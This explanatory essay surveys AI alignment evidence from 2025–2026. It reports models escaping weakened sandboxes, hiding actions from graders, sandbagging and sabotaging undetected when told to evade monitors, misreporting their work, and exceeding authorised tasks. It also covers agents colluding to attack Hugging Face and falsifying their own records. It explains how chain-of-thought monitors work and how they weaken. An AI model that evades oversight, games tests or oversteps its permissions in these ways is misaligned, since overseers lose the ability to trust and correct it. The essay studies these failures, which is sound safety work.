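Audits are meant to find bad behaviour before customers or colleagues do. In the automated audits Leike describes at Anthropic, an auditing agent receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, or a shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people. The agent tries to get the model to misbehave, and a third AI system reads the record and scores it. Leike calls this a very imperfect measure of alignment, but the best available. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was more aligned than Sonnet 4.5, which was much more aligned than the Claude models from May 2025.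 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

A newer test checks whether a model stays inside its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers let an agent work. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and gave its models more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. In those cases, the right thing to do is to give up and say so. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox:

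| Claude model | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell by more than 90% in the five months between the release of Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Developers can evidently correct a fault quickly once they know about it and can measure it.

Audits can disagree because each one covers only some situations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK AI Security Institute found that, in a simulation, Astra was more likely than Sol to attack software suppliers without authorisation. TNW reports that, with OpenAI's filters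 against hacking switched off, Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

Both results can be correct. OpenAI's simulation mostly covered ordinary programming, where there may be little reason to attack anyone. The institute counted completed attacks, so its figure also depends on the model's hacking skill. A company that published only the first result would give a misleading picture of the model.

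Outsiders also can't repeat every test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of the main results depend on Anthropic's internal tools or on settings that customers can't use. It adds that this is common in the industry and Anthropic explains more about how it compares models than OpenAI or Google does.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from all of these tests. In the OpenAI and Apollo Research study, models often mentioned in their chain of thought that someone might be testing them. Covert actions became less frequent when the researchers increased this awareness and more frequent when they reduced it, so part of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may have happened because the models recognised the tests.

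Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, but never when it suspects it is being tested. If it suspects this in 43% of tests, all of its misbehaviour comes from the other 57%, so its misbehaviour rate when it suspects nothing is 1% ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8%. If it suspects this in 95% of tests, that rate is 1% ÷ 0.05, or 20%. Evaluation awareness therefore distorts test results fairly little at first, but a great deal once a model suspects it is being tested in almost every test.

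The LessWrong user cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic looked inside each model during its audits and scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced something it chose to do. The share of records scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

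Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The 43% looks like a violation of that principle, but it might include harmless choices that the principles allow, such as remarking that a scenario seems artificial. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even whether it changes it for better or worse. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit results for awareness.

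Greater awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in the sandbox test. Between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, the share of records in which the model didn't suspect a test fell from 65% to 57%. If the model escaped only when it suspected nothing, and nothing else had changed, the escape rate would have fallen from 21% to about 18%. It fell to 3.1%. This calculation is rough because the awareness figures come from other audits, and a weakened sandbox full of impossible tasks might be much easier to recognise as a test.

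Leike has better evidence about an older model. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that caused much of the model's evaluation awareness. The model became both less aware and less misaligned, whereas it should have looked worse if awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour. Leike concludes that awareness accounts for little of the progress made in 2025. That is reassuring about Opus 4.5, but awareness has risen across the four later models that Anthropic compared.

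Tests of the most dangerous behaviour may also be the easiest for models to recognise. A request to refund a customer looks the same in a test as in real life, but a sudden chance to seize a data centre would make almost anyone suspect a test. The average rate at which models recognise tests could therefore understate the rate for the tests most relevant to catastrophe.

### Looking inside the model

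Interpretability researchers try to get around this problem by studying a model's internal activity. They look for patterns that appear when the model deals with a particular idea, such as concealment. They can test the connection by strengthening or weakening a pattern and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. During an audit, they can check which of these patterns are active while the model does something suspicious.

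Anthropic's figures for evaluation awareness come from this method. They are useful because a model doesn't always write down its suspicion that it is being tested, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 also sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted, and its internal activity suggested that it recognised these actions as transgressive. If so, explaining the rules again would do little to fix the problem.

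An earlier model, Mythos Preview, provided an even clearer case. In a training episode described in IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the system grading it but wrote nothing about this in its working notes, so someone who read only the notes would have missed it.

Interpretability methods still can't show that a model has no hidden aims. Researchers may misinterpret the patterns they find. They also understand only part of what goes on inside a large network, so an idea might be active in a form they don't know how to look for.

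### Reading the chain of thought

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a simpler method, in which a second AI system reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts, and flags signs of cheating or deception for people to review. It works best on problems the model can't solve without writing down the steps. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, called the method valuable but "fragile" in a 2025 paper.

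Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which would make it hard for them to hide anything there. But Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its chain of thought, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast presents the rise as an improvement, but it makes monitoring less reliable, because a model that can control its chain of thought can leave out whatever would reveal what it is hiding.

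OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The testers found no sign that it hid messages in innocent-looking text. The Stack quotes the model card as reporting that Astra's monitorability was "significantly lower" than Sol's at most output lengths.

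OpenAI points out that these results come mainly from tests in which it instructed Astra to hide, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol overall. So the results aren't evidence that Astra is secretly misaligned, but they mean that OpenAI would be less likely to notice if a similar model were. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

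Astra's design could make the problem worse in later models. It is a looped Transformer, a network that passes information through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

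### The attack on Hugging Face

Real incidents are a useful check on these tests. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

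METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. The first explanation, as The Decoder reported it, was that they were trying to steal the solutions. But according to METR, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them.

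On this reading, the attack was reward hacking on a huge scale. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's account of their motive suggests that they were seeking lasting power. But some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, so an agent rewarded for its own score can still cooperate with others against its developers' wishes.

The incident also shows the limits of training on rules. Agents noted in their chains of thought that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks, but joined it anyway. Mythos 5 similarly seemed to know that some of its actions were transgressive.

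METR could reconstruct the agents' motives afterwards because OpenAI gave it about 1,300 records that included their unedited chain of thought. But monitoring such records is of little use if agents can alter them, and these agents had studied how to do so. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

METR's account has its own weaknesses. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it points this out.

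Monitoring worked better in a smaller incident on 20 September. An OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. That response was fast enough for a conversation with a chatbot, but it might be too slow for an agent that could copy itself elsewhere.

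Less dramatic failures also occur in everyday use. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it got around a restriction to reach data that required payment or an access code. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact.

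### What companies conclude from their tests

Alignment tests can affect whether a company releases a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

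Mint also reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at sticking with difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The same training can produce both, because an agent rewarded for finishing a job learns to keep going when it meets an obstacle, and a missing permission can be one such obstacle.

The decision is a point in favour of current methods, since OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a planned product because of it. But testers could see these faults, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would have caught a model that behaved well throughout testing for the wrong reasons.

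Anthropic uses its own evidence to rate the risk that misalignment in its models leads to catastrophic harm. In April 2026 it rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also admitted to errors in training, monitoring and security that would be unacceptable with more capable systems. The rating for Mythos 5 in June was also very low, as Anthropic confirmed in a correction. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to low because incidents during hacking tests had made the company less certain. The rating stayed at low in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 and for Mythos 5.2 in November.

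The rating worsened during the same months that the models' sandbox scores improved. That is reasonable, because the incidents had shown that Anthropic knew less about its models than it had thought.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that pervasive, severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It also lists ways this argument could be wrong. The models might be better at hiding than Anthropic believes, their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, and evaluation awareness might be more common than measurements suggest.

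Part of this argument will weaken as models get better at hiding what they do. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2 as saying that the model is better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several tests, especially when nobody can see its reasoning. Anthropic still considers the model's ability to act covertly low in absolute terms. That limit makes the model safe for now whatever its aims are, but it won't protect against a successor that can hide well.

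Outside readers mostly accept the low risk rating for present models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an independent review of the card, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, though it disputes Anthropic's judgement about how much the model speeds up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* notes that METR questioned the methods of Anthropic's risk report but also considered the risk low.

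### Hubinger and Leike on what comes next

Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike, who both work on alignment at Anthropic, consider current models fairly well aligned. They also think nobody has yet tested the crucial part, supervising systems that are smarter than people, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* points out. Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. He and Hubinger disagree about how reassuring success is under those conditions.

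In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in late 2025, Hubinger uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of how hard alignment might be. At the easy end, alignment is like building steam engines, where engineers can fix each fault as it appears. Harder levels compare it to the Apollo programme and then to P versus NP, an unsolved question in computer science. Hubinger expects developers to cope if alignment is as easy as steam engines, but thinks there has been little evidence against it being as hard as the Apollo programme.

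As evidence, he compares his earlier worries with what has happened since. At the start of 2024, he described three ways a model might become misaligned and estimated how likely each was to become a catastrophic problem.

| Cause of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce it | 5–10% | Now 1–5%, since larger models have not shown it |
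| Later training accidentally brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Long training on real-world goals creates an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and developers have hardly met it yet |

The second cause is the one that fixes like Anthropic's have addressed. Hubinger thinks these were easy cases because the misalignment was easy to detect. The models wrote their bad intentions in their chains of thought, did obviously harmful things such as blackmail, and took invented scenarios to be real. He suspects that this behaviour came partly from stories about evil AI. A more capable model could instead imitate its own best guess at how a real misaligned superintelligence would behave, and it would then hide its misalignment much better.

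Nobody has properly tested the third cause. Training a model to run a business profitably for years would directly reward gathering money and influence, and could produce the kind of schemer Carlsmith describes. Hubinger thinks companies are clearly moving towards this kind of training.

Leike relies on the trend in audit results, which improved a lot over six months of 2025 while reinforcement learning expanded. He had feared that this expansion would make the results worse, but fairly simple measures were enough to improve them. He doesn't claim that those measures would work on a superintelligence. He thinks people only have to align a system about as good at alignment research as they are, whose work they could still check, and then let it work on aligning a superintelligence. He also expects the change from today's models to that system to be gradual enough for safeguards to keep up.

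Hubinger also supports this plan, but he doubts that it avoids the hard problems. The system that does the research has to be trustworthy, and making it trustworthy might already require solving some of them. He and Leike differ mainly over whether models will become good enough at alignment research before they learn to hide misalignment from the people checking them. Leike's optimism is justified if they do. Otherwise, developers could hand the research to a system that passes every test and still has the wrong aims.

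The 2026 results support Leike on some points and Hubinger on others. The fall in sandbox escapes from 39% to 3.1% is the kind of rapid correction Leike describes. But as Hubinger's argument would predict, evaluation awareness has increased, Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, and Mythos 5.2 is better at concealment than earlier Claude models. Tests are therefore becoming less informative even as models behave better on them. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that models do become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

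More good audit scores won't settle the disagreement, because Hubinger already accepts that current models do well where people can check them. An optimist could reply, much as Christiano does to Yudkowsky, that each aligned model only has to help people check a slightly more capable one. That works only if every model in the chain is trustworthy, and a model with a hidden fault might approve a successor with the same fault.

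Hubinger's own proposal would be more informative. Researchers can train a model to have a fault that its answers don't reveal, then test whether interpretability tools find it and whether a proposed remedy removes it. Because they know what the fault is, they can measure how often the method fails. If auditors reliably found such faults in increasingly capable models, including models trained to pursue long-term goals, that would be good evidence for Leike's view. Some doubt would remain about accidental faults, which may differ from those researchers know how to create.

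## Could alignment catch up, through automated research or a slower pace?

Alignment could catch up if AI sped up alignment research more than capabilities research, or if developers advanced capabilities more slowly. AI agents can already reduce some failures that tests can measure, but nobody has shown that these agents can establish whether a much stronger system is safe. AI also speeds up capabilities research.

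### Each generation helps to align the next

Leike and Hubinger both want AI systems to take over much of alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how this might work. Developers first build an agent that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that it isn't scheming. Many copies of it then work with human researchers to align the next, slightly more capable agent and to estimate the probability that the new agent is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developers use the new agent to help align its own successor, and people hand over more of the research with each generation.

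Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), supports automating alignment research mainly because time may be short. If AI does most of the work on capabilities while alignment still depends on a few slow humans, he thinks the humans will run out of time unless developers hold back a great deal. His target is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He thinks building one is much easier than building an aligned superintelligence. It can't be harder, since anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build an AI that does this research.

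Using AI to do alignment research works only if people can check the research more easily than they could have done it themselves. Otherwise they have to rely on the work of an AI that they don't yet know they can trust.

### What people can check

Carlsmith thinks the prospects for automating alignment research depend on the kind of research. He is fairly optimistic about two kinds. One tries to improve a metric, such as how often a model complies with harmful requests. The other resembles ordinary science, where people argue over what an experiment means and then run another. He worries more about conceptual research, such as an argument that a method will still work on a far more capable system. People can evaluate such an argument only by thinking and arguing about it, and fields that rely on this, like philosophy and futurism, have long-running disagreements.

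Bowkis and colleagues argue that every generation in the plan needs some difficult judgements of this kind. Since nobody can safely give a powerful AI a real chance to cause a disaster, developers have to judge how much they can learn from substitutes such as honesty tests.

They also have to combine many results that may share a mistake. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new agent is scheming, then receives ten reassuring papers, each twice as likely to reach that result if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same untested assumption and are either all right or all wrong, they provide only as much evidence as one paper, and the chance falls only to 33%.

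Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to read. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistake, as they did with the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible "aether". But a mistaken safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone found the error.

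All of this could happen without deliberate sabotage by the AI. The paper doesn't measure how often reviewers would miss such errors, but it gives examples of current models misreporting their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

The best evidence that automated alignment research can work comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They deliberately chose failures that existing tests can measure:

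| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
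| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model, and shared the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data, and a second AI system read their code before it ran.

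The score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on an honesty test has closed half of its gap to 100%. The agents had three to five tests for each failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so the agents had to improve the model's score on every test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

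Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the improvement carried over to other tests only when agents worked on several tests that measured the same failure in different ways, rather than on one test at a time.

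For seven of the failures, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its results. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

The comparison favours the agents because the humans had one try, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were probably lucky. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20% on average, but Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers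 received $150 an hour.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, and warns that later models may not.

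Chen and colleagues also tested using a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

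An earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, came closer to the harder problem. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they outperformed human researchers. As in the later experiment, the agents could try an idea and see a score, so neither experiment shows that agents can judge a safety argument that has no score.

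Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. They didn't test whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks, the kind of training that worries Hubinger most. Some failures may be too new or too rare to have a test.

### Would a good enough researcher already be dangerous?

Yudkowsky and others object that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. The plan is circular if developers need an aligned AI to learn how to align AI.

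Carlsmith replies that an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to do alignment research. He expects any AI that could take control from humanity to be able to do it at an expert level, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. If he is right, AIs that can do this research will arrive no later than dangerous ones. But they might arrive at the same time, and then developers would be asking a system they can't trust for help. A scheming AI could sabotage its research or pretend to be less able than it is.

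The objection is strongest against one brilliant AI that delivers a complete solution, and weaker against thousands of small experiments whose results people can check. Today's agents already do some of these experiments. Carlsmith would automate such experiments first and use them to improve interpretability and other ways of evaluating AI, which could then help people judge conceptual work. He is "cautiously optimistic" that an expert-level AI researcher doesn't require major conceptual advances, but he doesn't rule out that it does.

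### AI also speeds up capabilities research

An AI that can write code and run experiments can work on capabilities as easily as on alignment. On 28 September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, warned that automating AI research could cause an "intelligence explosion", squeezing years of progress into months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their paper. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but developers can run many copies of an AI at once, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Those copies could build better successors.

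Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, adds that the researchers consider an intelligence explosion far from certain. A shortage of computing power, slow training runs, tasks that are hard to automate, or diminishing returns could prevent it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise argues that growth approaching infinity by a fixed date is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Much depends on how long it takes for each AI to help build its successor.

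AI is doing more of the research. Stan reports, from Anthropic's figures, that AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see this kind of change as the start of a feedback loop, while others see it as the use of ordinary tools, as when spreadsheets replaced paper.

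AI could do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Public measurements don't clearly show this yet. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the 15 points a year that Epoch AI had already found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. But Amodei can see unreleased models and the work behind them, which a public index doesn't cover.

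### What happens if both speed up?

Automation alone may not help alignment catch up. Suppose, for example, that at today's pace alignment methods need ten more years of work and a dangerous system is six years away.

| Scenario | Alignment ready after | Dangerous system after | Is alignment in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 10 years | 6 years | No |
| Both ten times as fast | 1 year | 0.6 years | No |
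| Alignment ten times as fast, capabilities five times | 1 year | 1.2 years | Yes |
| Today's pace, with capabilities delayed by a year | 10 years | 7 years | No |
| Both ten times as fast, with capabilities delayed by a year | 1 year | 1.6 years | Yes |

If alignment and capabilities research speed up equally, capabilities still arrive first. Alignment then lags by about five months instead of four years, but people also have far less time to notice problems and respond.

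Chen and colleagues suggest why automation might speed up alignment research less than capabilities research. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took about half an hour. Harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so experiments on them would take much longer, while capabilities research would still get quick feedback.

The last row of the table shows that slowing down and automating research can work together. A one-year delay achieves little if alignment needs ten more years of research, but it is enough if AI cuts those ten years to one. This assumes that alignment research continues at full speed during the delay, using AI systems good enough to make it ten times faster.

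### Amodei's extra year or two

In his September essay, Amodei wants companies to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he doesn't ask them to halt development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if people used it to advance alignment. He would also use the time for interpretability, testing and more careful operations.

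He proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

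Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to let evaluators in, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to expand.

Companies have shown that they can pause training briefly. According to Axios, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. Stan reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September. These pauses followed incidents with the companies' own agents. A few weeks may be enough to repair a faulty test environment, but Amodei wants much more time for research.

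In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from building AI depends on how developers and governments behave, and is not a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. He also proposed principles for legislation. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work and moderate caution can make the danger small. Their disagreement affects how much the extra year or two would help. That time may be plenty if alignment is at the steam-engine end of Olah's scale of difficulty, but if it is closer to P versus NP, nobody can say whether two years or fifty would be enough.

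### The case against slowing down

Competition with rivals is the most serious practical obstacle to slowing down. The United States leads China by only about six months, by MIRI's estimate, so it can't gain a year or two without China's cooperation or a larger lead. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against model theft so that a slowdown doesn't let China pull ahead.

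*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. It cites a mathematical model of a race between two countries. When the leader pauses and the follower rushes to catch up, the model's solution is for the follower to become more afraid of a catastrophe. Taking away its chips doesn't change that. Export controls could still buy time by slowing the follower, but evidence of danger may do more to make it want to stop.

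Verification is also hard. Satellites could count the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit, but from the outside a data centre training a more powerful AI looks the same as one running an existing AI for users. Evaluators inside companies could see the difference, but only in countries that let them in. The researchers who warned of an intelligence explosion want governments to develop verification tools before they need an agreement.

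Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's proposal. Within three days, Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. The Chinese response was predictable, since Amodei had called for chip controls.

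A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows that people can die when medical progress is delayed. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths and that a slowdown postponed this by a year. Then 30 million more people would die. If we compare the average number of lives lost, as Gowers does, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily believe that a well-used year would do this, but someone who puts it at 0.1% could not.

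### What the time would have to produce

Extra time lowers the risk only if people use it to learn something they would otherwise have learned too late. Higher scores on existing tests would help a little, but it would help much more to have better ways to judge both systems that recognise tests and research that people can't easily check.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how often checking methods fail by testing them on tasks where someone already knows the right answer. In one experiment, a team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. In another, non-experts would supervise work that experts can grade. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict the rare failures of the next generation of AI from what researchers knew about earlier ones, and then comparing its predictions with what happens.

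The timing of a slowdown also matters. If developers slow down too early, they have only weaker AI systems to study and to help with research, but if they wait too long, the systems they need to study may already be dangerous. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which suggests useful work doesn't have to wait for stronger ones.

Researchers could also find in that time that alignment is harder than developers hope. Carlsmith thinks automated research would still be valuable in that case, because it could provide evidence that persuades people not to build superintelligence.
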